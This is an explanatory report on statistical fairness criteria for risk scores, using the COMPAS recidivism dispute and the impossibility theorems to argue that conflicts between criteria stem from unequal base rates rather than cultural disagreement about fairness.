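# How conflicts between statistical fairness criteria are mistaken for cultural disagreement about fairness

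## The three criteria and the dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. Courts have used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial and, in some states, what sentence to pass. Since 2016 COMPAS has been the best-known example in research on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly. That year, two analyses of the same defendants' scores reached opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS was biased against Black people, although the main figures in both were correct.

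The accusation came from ProPublica, an American news organisation. It used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to court records to see who had been arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, reported that COMPAS made mistakes about equally often with Black and white defendants, but tended to rate Black defendants' risk too high and white defendants' risk too low.

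Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores predicted equally well for Black and white defendants. In each group, about 60 percent of the defendants rated as higher risk were arrested again. The company argued that unbiased scoring would produce unequal error rates because the two groups' scores are distributed differently. ProPublica agreed that Black defendants in the county were more likely to be rearrested, and that an accurate tool would therefore rate more of them as higher risk, but it stood by its findings.

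### The figures

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Counting errors requires a yes-or-no prediction, so analysts choose a cut-off, called the threshold, and count anyone who scores at or above it as flagged. ProPublica set the threshold at 5 because Northpointe's guide for practitioners described both medium and high scores as drawing more interest from supervision agencies.

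Every defendant then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the tool flagged them and whether police arrested them again. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the companion article on method, gives these counts:

| | Black, not flagged | Black, flagged | White, not flagged | White, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 (true negatives) | 805 (false positives) | 1,139 (true negatives) | 349 (false positives) |
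| New arrest within two years | 532 (false negatives) | 1,369 (true positives) | 461 (false negatives) | 505 (true positives) |

The table's rows give the error rates. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (45 percent) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23 percent). These false positive rates are the core of ProPublica's case. The false negative rate, the share of people who did reoffend whom the tool had not flagged, was higher for white defendants, at 48 percent compared with 28 percent for Black defendants.

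COMPAS flagged 2,174 Black defendants, of whom 1,369 (63 percent) were arrested again. It flagged 854 white defendants, of whom 505 (59 percent) were arrested again. Northpointe argues that COMPAS is fair because these two percentages are close.

The two readings are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in its reply to Northpointe. It described the 45 percent as a share of the Black defendants whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, when it is a share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. Among the Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 37 percent had no new arrest, compared with 41 percent of the flagged white defendants, so white defendants did slightly worse on that measure. The 45 and 37 percent figures have the same numerator, the 805 Black defendants who were flagged but did not reoffend. Only the denominator differs, but that changes which group seems to be treated worse.

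The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, attributed the two readings to the different perspectives of judges and defendants, and said a system could be unbiased from the first perspective and biased from the second. A judge sees the score but doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, so it is useful to know how often people with that score do. A defendant who is not going to reoffend is concerned with how likely the tool is to flag such a person anyway.

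The table also shows each group's base rate, which is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs. The base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454). Chouldechova (2017) used the same two rates when she reanalysed the data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

These base rates count arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what defendants do. They are also probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in building its two-year file that left too large a share of reoffenders in it. Correcting the error lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also changes the share of flagged people who reoffended, the kind of figure Northpointe relied on, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative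 rates, so ProPublica's central disparity remains.

### The criteria defined

A risk score is, strictly speaking, an estimated probability, so a score of 0.6 means a 60 percent chance of the outcome. In the formulas below, P(A | B) is the share of people with B who also have A. Y is 1 for a person who has the outcome and 0 for a person who does not, S is the score, and G is the group. The base rate of group g is P(Y = 1 | G = g). With a threshold t, the system flags everyone for whom S ≥ t.

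Calibration holds when

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of the outcome in each group, so that 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. A person who objects that the score exaggerates the danger from people like them is objecting to a failure of calibration. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so researchers can check only a looser version of calibration, whether each score goes with the same rate of rearrest in both groups. Chouldechova found that it roughly does. ProPublica's own survival analysis found that Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every risk category, so by this test alone the scores, if anything, understated Black defendants' risk.

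Predictive parity is the yes-or-no counterpart of calibration:

P(Y = 1 | flagged, G = g) is the same for every group g.

In the table, this is true positives divided by everyone flagged, the 63 and 59 percent above. It is the relevant measure when the complaint is that a flag is less trustworthy for members of one group. Calibration and predictive parity usually occur together, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold. Suppose a system flags everyone at 0.5 or above, and the flagged members of one group mostly have scores near 0.9 while those of the other mostly have scores near 0.5. Each score means the same thing in both groups, yet a far larger share of the flagged people in the first group will turn out to have the outcome.

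Equalized odds is the criterion behind ProPublica's complaint. It holds when both error rates match across groups:

The false positive rate, P(flagged | Y = 0, G = g), and the false negative rate, P(not flagged | Y = 1, G = g), are each the same for every group g.

The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalized odds in 2016, and Chouldechova calls a closely related condition error rate balance. Any predictor of human behaviour will get some people wrong, and the complaint here is about which group bears the errors. In ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Srebro described one group as "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. ProPublica's other well-known finding was that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the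 same age and sex, with the same prior record and the same later conduct. Because that comparison holds later conduct fixed, it is closer to a test of error rates than to a test of calibration.

Chouldechova tried the whole range of COMPAS cut-offs and found unequal error rates at all of them. Some critics of ProPublica said that 5 was too low a bar for calling anyone high risk, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. The conflict is not specific to COMPAS. Chouldechova also proved that no useful but imperfect tool can have both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ.

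The remaining criterion, demographic parity, leaves the outcome out altogether:

P(flagged | G = g) is the same for every group g.

COMPAS flagged 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white ones, so it fails demographic parity by a wide margin, though neither party based its argument on this criterion. Chouldechova thought it was hard to justify for predicting crime and better suited to hiring or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for selecting the same proportion of people from each group. The usual objection to demographic parity is that even a perfectly accurate prediction would fail it when base rates differ. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, contrasts this objection with the concern that demographic parity is meant to address, which is that the records themselves may be skewed. If the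 police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, they will make more arrests there, and a tool that matches the arrest records will reproduce the difference. How much this concern matters depends on how far one trusts the data, and the formula cannot determine that.

If predictive parity counts as a form of calibration, there are three distinct criteria. All three compare groups with one another, which limits what they can establish. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing anyone before trial for what they might do is open to objection, and that objection would remain even if a tool passed every test above. Narayanan regards the criteria as diagnostics at best, which can indicate that something in the wider system may be discriminatory.

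### Relativism and culture

Chouldechova remarks that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The formulas define when a criterion holds, but not which criterion a system ought to meet or how to weigh several of them. That choice of fairness target is a moral one, and people in different places may well make it differently. Such differences are often described as "relativism", a word with two meanings that need separating.

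Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that cultures differ in their basic moral judgements, which anthropologists and psychologists can gather evidence for or against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives a fairly strong version, on which the disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. Metaethical relativism is the philosophical claim that moral judgements are true only relative to a culture or some other framework. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" might be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but neither true nor false apart from any framework. The descriptive claim could be true and the metaethical one false if some of the cultures that disagree are mistaken. Most arguments for metaethical relativism start from moral disagreement, but they need further premises to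 support that conclusion.

Both claims depend on what counts as a culture. By 1952 two anthropologists had collected 164 definitions. This report uses the elements that *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) finds in most definitions. On this definition, a culture is a fairly stable set of values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artefacts that a population shares. The values and norms matter most for judgements about fairness. The population might equally be a nation, a religious community, a profession or a social class.

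Researchers mostly sample by country, which is convenient and sometimes defensible, because schools, laws and news media tend to be national. Taras and colleagues argued that country can stand in for culture only if people within a country hold similar values and those values differ from other countries'. They pooled 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scheme for measuring cultural values and found that about 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. Hofstede himself had reported that country of residence accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in answers to his survey. These studies used questionnaires about work-related values, so the 80 percent may not carry over exactly to judgements about bail or lending. Even so, country would have to explain much more of the variation before one could infer a person's moral views from their nationality. Many borders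 are also a poor guide to culture because colonial powers drew them with little regard for who lived on either side. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

The habit of treating countries as cultures is just as strong in research on AI and culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) reports that studies of language technology most often define cultures by national borders. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises this practice for hiding ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within countries, and cites a test set that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field, accepts nationality, language and region as simplified proxies that can be useful, provided that researchers state and justify the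 choice. On that view, a gap between two national averages is evidence about two countries, and researchers need a further argument to treat it as evidence about two cultures.

When one party defends predictive parity and another defends equal error rates, it is a mistake to infer that they come from different moral traditions and that the right fairness target therefore depends on where a system is used. ProPublica and Northpointe shared a country and a legal system, and they were arguing about the arrest records of a single county. Sharing a country does not guarantee sharing a culture, as the 80 percent figure implies, but even a single Broward County judge who wanted both predictive parity and equal error rates would have faced the same conflict.

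## Why the criteria conflict

The judge's difficulty would come from arithmetic, as a made-up example shows. Two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A 500 people have the outcome of interest, and in group B 300 do, so the base rates are 50 and 30 percent. The table compares three imperfect tools, each meeting one criterion. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across the two groups.

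| Tool | Group | Flagged | Correctly flagged | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV | A | 500 | 400 | 80% | 20% (100 of 500) | 20% (100 of 500) | 50% |
| Equal PPV | B | 300 | 240 | 80% | 8.6% (60 of 700) | 20% (60 of 300) | 30% |
| Equal error rates | A | 500 | 400 | 80% | 20% (100 of 500) | 20% (100 of 500) | 50% |
| Equal error rates | B | 380 | 240 | 63.2% | 20% (140 of 700) | 20% (60 of 300) | 38% |
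| Equal selection | A | 400 | 320 | 80% | 16% (80 of 500) | 36% (180 of 500) | 40% |
| Equal selection | B | 400 | 240 | 60% | 22.9% (160 of 700) | 20% (60 of 300) | 40% |

Each tool meets the criterion in its name and fails the other two. The equal-PPV tool and the equal-error tool have identical results in group A, and in group B both flag 240 of the 300 people with the outcome. But the equal-error tool flags 80 more people in group B who do not have the outcome. This raises group B's false positive rate from 8.6 to 20 percent, the same as the rate in group A, but lowers group B's PPV from 80 to 63 percent.

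The proofs show that no tool, however well designed, can pass every test, except in special cases that differ from one pair of criteria to the next.

### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Chouldechova's proof uses an equation that links four quantities within a single group: the base rate p, the PPV, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Deriving it takes only counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. The other (1 − p)N people do not have the outcome, and the tool wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of them.

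Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. At a PPV of 80 percent, for instance, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Therefore

(1 − p)N × FPR = pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the groups' false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. The odds are 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. With the equal-PPV tool, group B's false positive rate of 8.6 percent is 3/7 of group A's 20 percent. Redesigning the tool cannot remove this difference while PPV and FNR stay equal, because the odds depend on the groups.

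The identity does not determine which rate has to differ, or by how much. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, points out that a tool can have equal PPVs and equal false negative rates if its false positive rates differ. The equal-PPV tool is an example. COMPAS had near-equal PPVs, so its error rates had to differ somewhat, but that alone does not explain an imbalance as large as the one ProPublica found. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility "as a cover for obvious injustices".

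There are three exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the odds are equal too and the conflict disappears. A tool that never flags anyone correctly can also meet the criteria, but it would be useless. The important exception is a tool with no false positives. Its PPV is 100 percent, so the factor (1 − PPV)/PPV is zero and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

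A tool can have both predictive parity and equal error rates without being perfect. Suppose it flags 400 people in group A and 240 in group B, all correctly, but misses a fifth of the people with the outcome in each group. Among the people it doesn't flag, 17 percent have the outcome in group A (100 of 600) and 8 percent in group B (60 of 760). Miconi's stricter definition of equal predictive value also covers unflagged people, so this tool doesn't meet it.

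### Calibrated scores

Judges often see a score rather than a flag, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the corresponding result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score has no error rates until someone chooses a threshold, so they used averages. They required the two groups to have equal average scores among people without the outcome, and also among people with the outcome, and called these two conditions balance. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the averages are the false positive rate and one minus the false negative rate, so balance generalises equalized odds.

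Call the average score x among people without the outcome and y among people with it. Calibration fixes how x and y combine. If 100 people have a score of 0.6, their scores add up to 60, and calibration means that 60 of them have the outcome. The same reasoning works at every other score. Across a whole group, then, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, and the average score equals the base rate p. That average is also a mixture of x and y, weighted by how many people are without the outcome and how many are with it:

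(1 − p)x + py = p.

With balance, x and y are the same in both groups. Group A's equation is 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, or y = 1 − x. Group B's is 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. Substituting 1 − x for y in group B's equation gives 0.7x + 0.3 − 0.3x = 0.3, so 0.4x = 0, which means x = 0 and y = 1. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so these averages are possible only if everyone without the outcome scores exactly 0 and everyone with it scores exactly 1, which is perfect prediction.

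Nothing depends on the particular base rates. The general equation rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y),

which contains the same odds as Chouldechova's identity. If the odds differ between groups while x and y do not, the equation can hold for both groups only when 1 − y is zero, and then x is zero as well.

The exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates make calibration and balance compatible, but a score does not automatically satisfy both. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always satisfies both, but it does not help a judge tell people apart. Whether a more informative score can also satisfy both depends on the data. If people with the same recorded characteristics must get the same score, Kleinberg and colleagues show that determining whether such a score exists is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe the problem has no efficient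 general solution. Even when base rates are equal, requiring balance may reduce accuracy, because the most accurate calibrated score may not be balanced.

### Demographic parity against the other two

The people a tool flags are those it flags correctly plus those it flags wrongly. Write TPR, the true positive rate, for 1 − FNR. The share of a group that the tool flags is then p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which rearranges to

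share flagged = FPR + p(TPR − FPR).

If a tool has equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

gap in shares flagged = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

The equal-error tool flags 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other. This gap of 0.12 is the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, or 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2). The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean the tool predicts no better than chance. Perfect prediction reconciles calibration with equalized odds, but it makes this conflict as severe as possible, because TPR − FPR is then 1 and the gap equals the full difference in base rates.

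In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh (2026) recommends comparing base rates before requiring demographic parity. This is easy to forget because anyone can check demographic parity from the decisions alone, whereas checking equalized odds requires reliable records of who had the outcome.

Calibration conflicts even more directly with demographic parity, which requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and hence the same average. The average of a calibrated score in each group is that group's base rate. If the base rates differ, no calibrated score can have equal averages, even when prediction is perfect or useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves all three pairwise conflicts between the criteria in a single theorem.

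This conflict depends on requiring full calibration. Predictive parity alone is compatible with demographic parity. A tool could flag 400 people in each group, 240 of them correctly, so that both groups had a PPV of 60 percent and 40 percent of their members flagged. It would miss 52 percent of the people with the outcome in group A, compared with 20 percent in group B. Among the people it left unflagged, 43 percent would have the outcome in group A and 10 percent in group B. The conflict would return if these last two rates also had to be equal.

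Apart from the exceptions above, any two of the three criteria conflict when base rates are unequal, so dropping one does not let a tool meet the other two.

### How much a tolerance helps

In practice nobody needs two rates to match to the last decimal place, so it matters how quickly the conflict eases when the criteria need to hold only roughly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose that calibration and balance hold to within a proportion ε. Then either the two base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or the average score among people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

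f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1 percent, f(ε) is about 0.105, so two groups whose base rates differ by more than 10.5 points would need a score close to perfect. The formula is loose because it has to cover every possible pair of base rates. With a tolerance of 5 percent, f(ε) is about 0.32, so the theorem places no restriction on groups A and B, whose base rates differ by 20 points.

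Working directly with groups A and B gives a sharper answer. Calibration stays exact, but the averages x and y may each differ between the groups by up to 0.05. Calibration requires 1 − y = x in group A and 1 − y = 7x/3 in group B. The least accurate scores that meet these conditions have x = 0.125 and y = 0.875 in group A, and x = 0.075 and y = 0.825 in group B. The tolerance helps, but the score must still average above 0.8 among people who turn out to have the outcome, which is hard to achieve when predicting human behaviour.

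Smola and Smola derive a similar bound for demographic parity and equalized odds. For yes-or-no decisions it is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in shares flagged + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / gap in base rates.

The left side, TPR − FPR, measures how well the tool separates people with the outcome from people without it. The equal-error tool is exactly at the limit, since 0.6 = 0.12/0.2. If each gap on the right could be at most five points, TPR − FPR could not exceed 0.5 in the example. A tool that flags 80 percent of people with the outcome would then have to flag at least 30 percent of people without it.

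Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They had a computer count the combinations of rates for which a tool has equal or nearly equal PPV, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups. When these had to match exactly, it found solutions only for groups with equal base rates, as the theorem requires. Allowing differences of up to 10 percentage points raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found solutions for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases 20.

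For example, suppose a tool correctly flags 400 people in group A and 255 in group B, and wrongly flags 50 in A and 35 in B. The PPVs are 89 and 88 percent, the false positive rates 10 and 5 percent, and the false negative rates 20 and 15 percent, so no measure differs by more than five percentage points between the groups. This tool makes fewer mistakes overall than any of the three in the table, which fits Bell and colleagues' finding that there are more solutions at higher PPVs. But a five-point tolerance is generous when the rates are small. A person without the outcome is still twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, and ProPublica's original objection was to a ratio of about two.

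Bell and colleagues also give a formula for how much room a tolerance creates, but for a set of criteria that includes accuracy instead of PPV. For a tolerance of γ and base rates that differ by d, the fraction of all possible combinations of error rates that qualify is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a five-point tolerance and a 20-point difference in base rates, that is 75 percent. The figure is so high because equal error rates are much easier to combine with equal accuracy than with equal PPV. The equal-error tool, for example, has exactly equal accuracy, with 80 percent of its decisions correct in both groups.

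The researchers then tested 32 pairings of an outcome with a grouping such as sex or race, using real data that included Ukrainian school-leaving examinations, Taiwanese loans and American census survey records. In all but three pairings, they could find a set of people to flag that kept the three rates within a small tolerance. Whether a solution existed depended on more than the difference in base rates. For results in a German examination, rural and urban pupils had base rates of 27 and 9 percent, a difference of 18 points, and there was no solution. For travel times among racial groups in New York, the largest difference was 21 points, but the base rates were nearer to 50 percent, and solutions existed for flagging anywhere from 5 to 55 percent of people.

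A solution in these experiments shows that an acceptable set of decisions exists, but not that a model could make those decisions in advance. The program picked its sets from records in which the outcomes were already known, though the researchers made it include a fixed share of mistakes. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. Even so, their results are a good reason not to assume that the theorem settles every real case. For example, the exact theorem applies to two groups with base rates of 31 and 32 percent, but the conflict between the criteria is too small to worry about.

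### Giving up one of the error rates

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines keeping calibration exact and asking for only half of equalized odds, instead of loosening every criterion a little. Under this option, groups must match on one of the two error rates or on a weighted sum of them. The paper measures errors by average scores, so x stands for the false positive rate and 1 − y for the false negative rate.

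Their argument is easiest to see on a graph with x on one axis and 1 − y on the other. For a given group, every calibrated score falls on a straight line that starts at the origin, where prediction is perfect, and ends where everyone gets the base rate as their score. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which meet only at the origin. This is the geometric form of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Away from the origin, we can still choose a point on each line with the same x, which gives the groups equal false positive rates.

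A tool may have to make one group's scores worse to reach those points. Suppose the best possible calibrated scores have x = 0.2 in group A and x = 0.1 in group B. Group A's scores can't be improved, so the only way to make x equal is to make group B's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information. Here, the tool would report group B's base rate of 0.3 instead of the actual score for a randomly chosen half of the group. This raises x in group B to 0.2, but it also raises 1 − y from 0.23 to 0.47. Group A's 1 − y stays at 0.2, so equalising the false positive rates widens the difference in false negative rates from 3 percentage points to 27.

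Another method would not lower the error rates, because once x is chosen, the group's line determines 1 − y, and any other calibrated score with the same x has the same errors on average. Pleiss and colleagues also object to the randomness, since few people would accept a coin toss deciding whether a court saw their real score.

Sometimes even this is impossible. Group B's line ends at x = 0.3, so if the best score for group A had an x of 0.35, no calibrated score for group B would be bad enough to match it. Pleiss and colleagues found this with COMPAS. Matching the false positive rate of Black defendants would have required a score for white defendants worse than giving them all their group's base rate.

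The method did work on two other datasets. In predicting income, it equalised false negative rates between women and men but widened the gap in false positive rates. In predicting heart disease, where the researchers counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, the method added almost no error because the weighted error totals for middle-aged and older patients were already similar. The researchers concluded that it may be wiser to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

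### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to partly satisfy both criteria while giving up less. The proofs above apply two criteria to the same thing, either a score or a set of decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated, and require equal error rates only for the decisions made by applying a single threshold to it.

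The results of the equal-error tool in the table can be converted into calibrated scores by giving each person the actual rate of the outcome among members of their group with the same result. In group A, flagged people score 0.80 and the rest score 0.20. In group B, the scores are 0.63 and 0.10. A judge who applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone makes the same decisions as the original tool, with both error rates at 20 percent in both groups.

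This is consistent with both theorems. The average score among people without the outcome is 0.32 in group A and 0.20 in group B, so balance fails, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires. The PPVs are 80 and 63 percent, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that predictive values remain unequal under their method, making a flag more informative for one group than for the other. Someone who shares Northpointe's idea of fairness would still object to that difference.

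The method also has limits. It works only if some set of decisions has equal error rates across groups and, within each group, the outcome rate is at or above the threshold among flagged people and below it among the others. In the example, any threshold between 0.20 and 0.63 works, but at 0.7 the judge would flag nobody in group B. Better data widen the range of workable thresholds. As the threshold becomes very high or very low, fewer sets of decisions qualify, until the only ones left flag everyone or no one. The scores in the example are also crude, with only two values per group, and they depend on a person's group. Reich and Vijaykumar search for the most accurate scores that qualify, but decisions with equal error rates will generally differ from the most accurate decisions.

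Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS and removed the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found no way to do this on COMPAS data, even for one error rate. Both findings can be right because Pleiss and colleagues measured errors by average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar counted wrong decisions at a threshold.

### Finite lists of criteria

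No tool can meet every fairness criterion. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that a regulator also can't certify a tool as fair on the grounds that it meets every criterion on a finite list, even if those criteria are compatible.

In the proof, a criterion compares the average of some quantity that depends on a person's data across the two groups, and requires the averages to be equal. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for people the tool flags and 0 for everyone else. Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ in some way, there is always another comparison that comes out unequal, even when every comparison on the list comes out equal. For example, two groups could have the same average age and the same share of people over 40 but differ in the share over 60. Adding that comparison to the list doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the longer list as well.

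An impossibility result shows that certain criteria cannot all hold. A separate problem is that a tool can meet every criterion on a list that omits a relevant one, even when the base rates are equal. Miconi gives the realistic example of what he calls harshness, the number of people flagged for each person who actually has the outcome. Harshness is 1.0 in both groups for the equal-PPV tool, but for the equal-error tool it is 1.0 in group A and 1.27 in group B. By this measure, COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants (1.14) than on white defendants (0.88).

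The theorem implies that passing a fixed set of tests can't prove a tool fair in every respect. But the proof constructs the extra criterion mathematically, as the comparison that best separates the two groups, and people may not consider a difference on it unfair. Groups can differ in many ways that have no bearing on how a court or a bank ought to treat them. The list of criteria also doesn't always need to be long. In Smola and Smola's experiment with COMPAS data, two well-chosen comparisons left a remaining difference too small to measure.

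### What goes into the proofs

The inputs to the impossibility proofs are the base rate in each group, the predictions, and the outcomes. These quantities all come from counting people and don't include anyone's values.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove their theorem without assuming anything about where the data come from or how anyone arrives at the scores, and Miconi stresses that his version covers human predictions as well as algorithmic ones. If a bank manager or a council of village elders sorted the members of groups A and B by intuition and made the same numbers of mistakes as one of the tools, their results would fill the same row of the table.

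People's values affect which outcome they predict, which groups they compare and, once the criteria conflict, which fairness target they adopt. But these choices can affect the mathematical result only through the base rates, predictions and outcomes. If those were the same in two countries, their tools would fail exactly the same criteria, even if their citizens held opposite views about fairness. If the base rates in one country became equal across groups, the conflict there could disappear even if nobody's views about fairness changed.

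## The same conflict inside a single culture

Imagine a country whose citizens all want the courts' risk tool to have predictive parity, equalized odds and demographic parity. The population consists of groups A and B from the earlier example, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. Because these rates differ, no tool can meet all three criteria, even though the citizens agree completely about fairness.

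The citizens now have to decide what to give up, and they might agree about that too. If they all put equal error rates first, they will adopt the equal-error tool and all regret that its flags are less reliable in one group than the other. Or they might split, with some preferring to keep predictive parity. That would be a real moral disagreement, but between people who share a culture and voted the same way three times.

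People who disagree about fairness can also all accept the same tool. Suppose the citizens of a neighbouring country fall into three camps, each of which cares about a different criterion and thinks the other two worthless. Both of the country's groups have a base rate of 40 percent. If a tool flags 400 of every 1,000 people in each group, 320 of them correctly, its results are the same for both groups and all three camps will accept it. Whether the criteria conflict is therefore poor evidence of whether people agree about fairness.

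### Philosophers who share a tradition

The first country could resolve its conflict if its citizens were wrong to want all three criteria. Several philosophers have argued that some of these criteria have little to do with fairness. They all work in the analytic tradition, start from the same impossibility results and discuss COMPAS, but they disagree about which criteria matter.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's main example, a teacher grades two sections of a course and gives only As and Bs. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section 80 percent of the Bs are deserved. But 2 of the 20 papers that deserved an A in section 1 got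 a B (10 percent), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40 percent).

Filbert wrote an A paper in section 2 and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded him the same way there. Long concludes that Filbert has no valid complaint about how the procedure treats his group, and that unequal error rates alone don't make the procedure unfair.

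Long also considers what equalising the rates would require. Suppose a court used COMPAS scores to give money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, so equalising the rates would mean requiring a higher score from them before they were paid. Some would then get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid.

A defender of equal error rates can best reply by questioning whether Filbert's paper would have received the same grade in section 1, as Long's argument requires. That is plausible if the teacher ignores sections and the A papers in section 2 looked more like B papers. But a tool that uses group membership, or something close to it, might score the same person differently in the other group, and then the person does have a reason to wish they belonged to that group. The grades in the example also aren't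 calibrated. They have predictive parity for Bs, but 90 percent of the As in section 1 are deserved, compared with 60 percent in section 2.

Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. When courts needlessly jail many people from one community, each further mistake there may do more harm than the last. That added harm, rather than the unequal rates themselves, would justify a higher threshold for that community.

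In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden uses a different thought experiment to examine 11 criteria. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads for anyone above 0.5. A fairer predictor is hard to imagine. Hedden then divides the people between two rooms. For example, the first room might have 60 coins with a 0.8 chance of heads and 40 with a 0.05 chance, and the second might have 50 coins at 0.6 and 50 at 0.4. On average, 50 coins in each room will land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor predicts heads for 60 people in the first room and 50 in the second. Those predictions are right 80 percent of the time in the first room and 60 percent in the second, and the false positive rates are 24 and 40 percent. Calibration is the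 only one of the 11 criteria that Hedden's predictor meets, and he concludes that none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the coin example leaves out what is troubling about real predictions. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't measure a defendant's risk by releasing them many times. It has to estimate the risk from other people's records. They argue that predictions based on other people go against a person's claim to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that claim. Such predictions may have to meet further conditions to be fair, possibly including equal error rates. If this is right, Hedden has shown only that fair predictions don't always have to meet the ten criteria, and predictions from tools like COMPAS may still have to.

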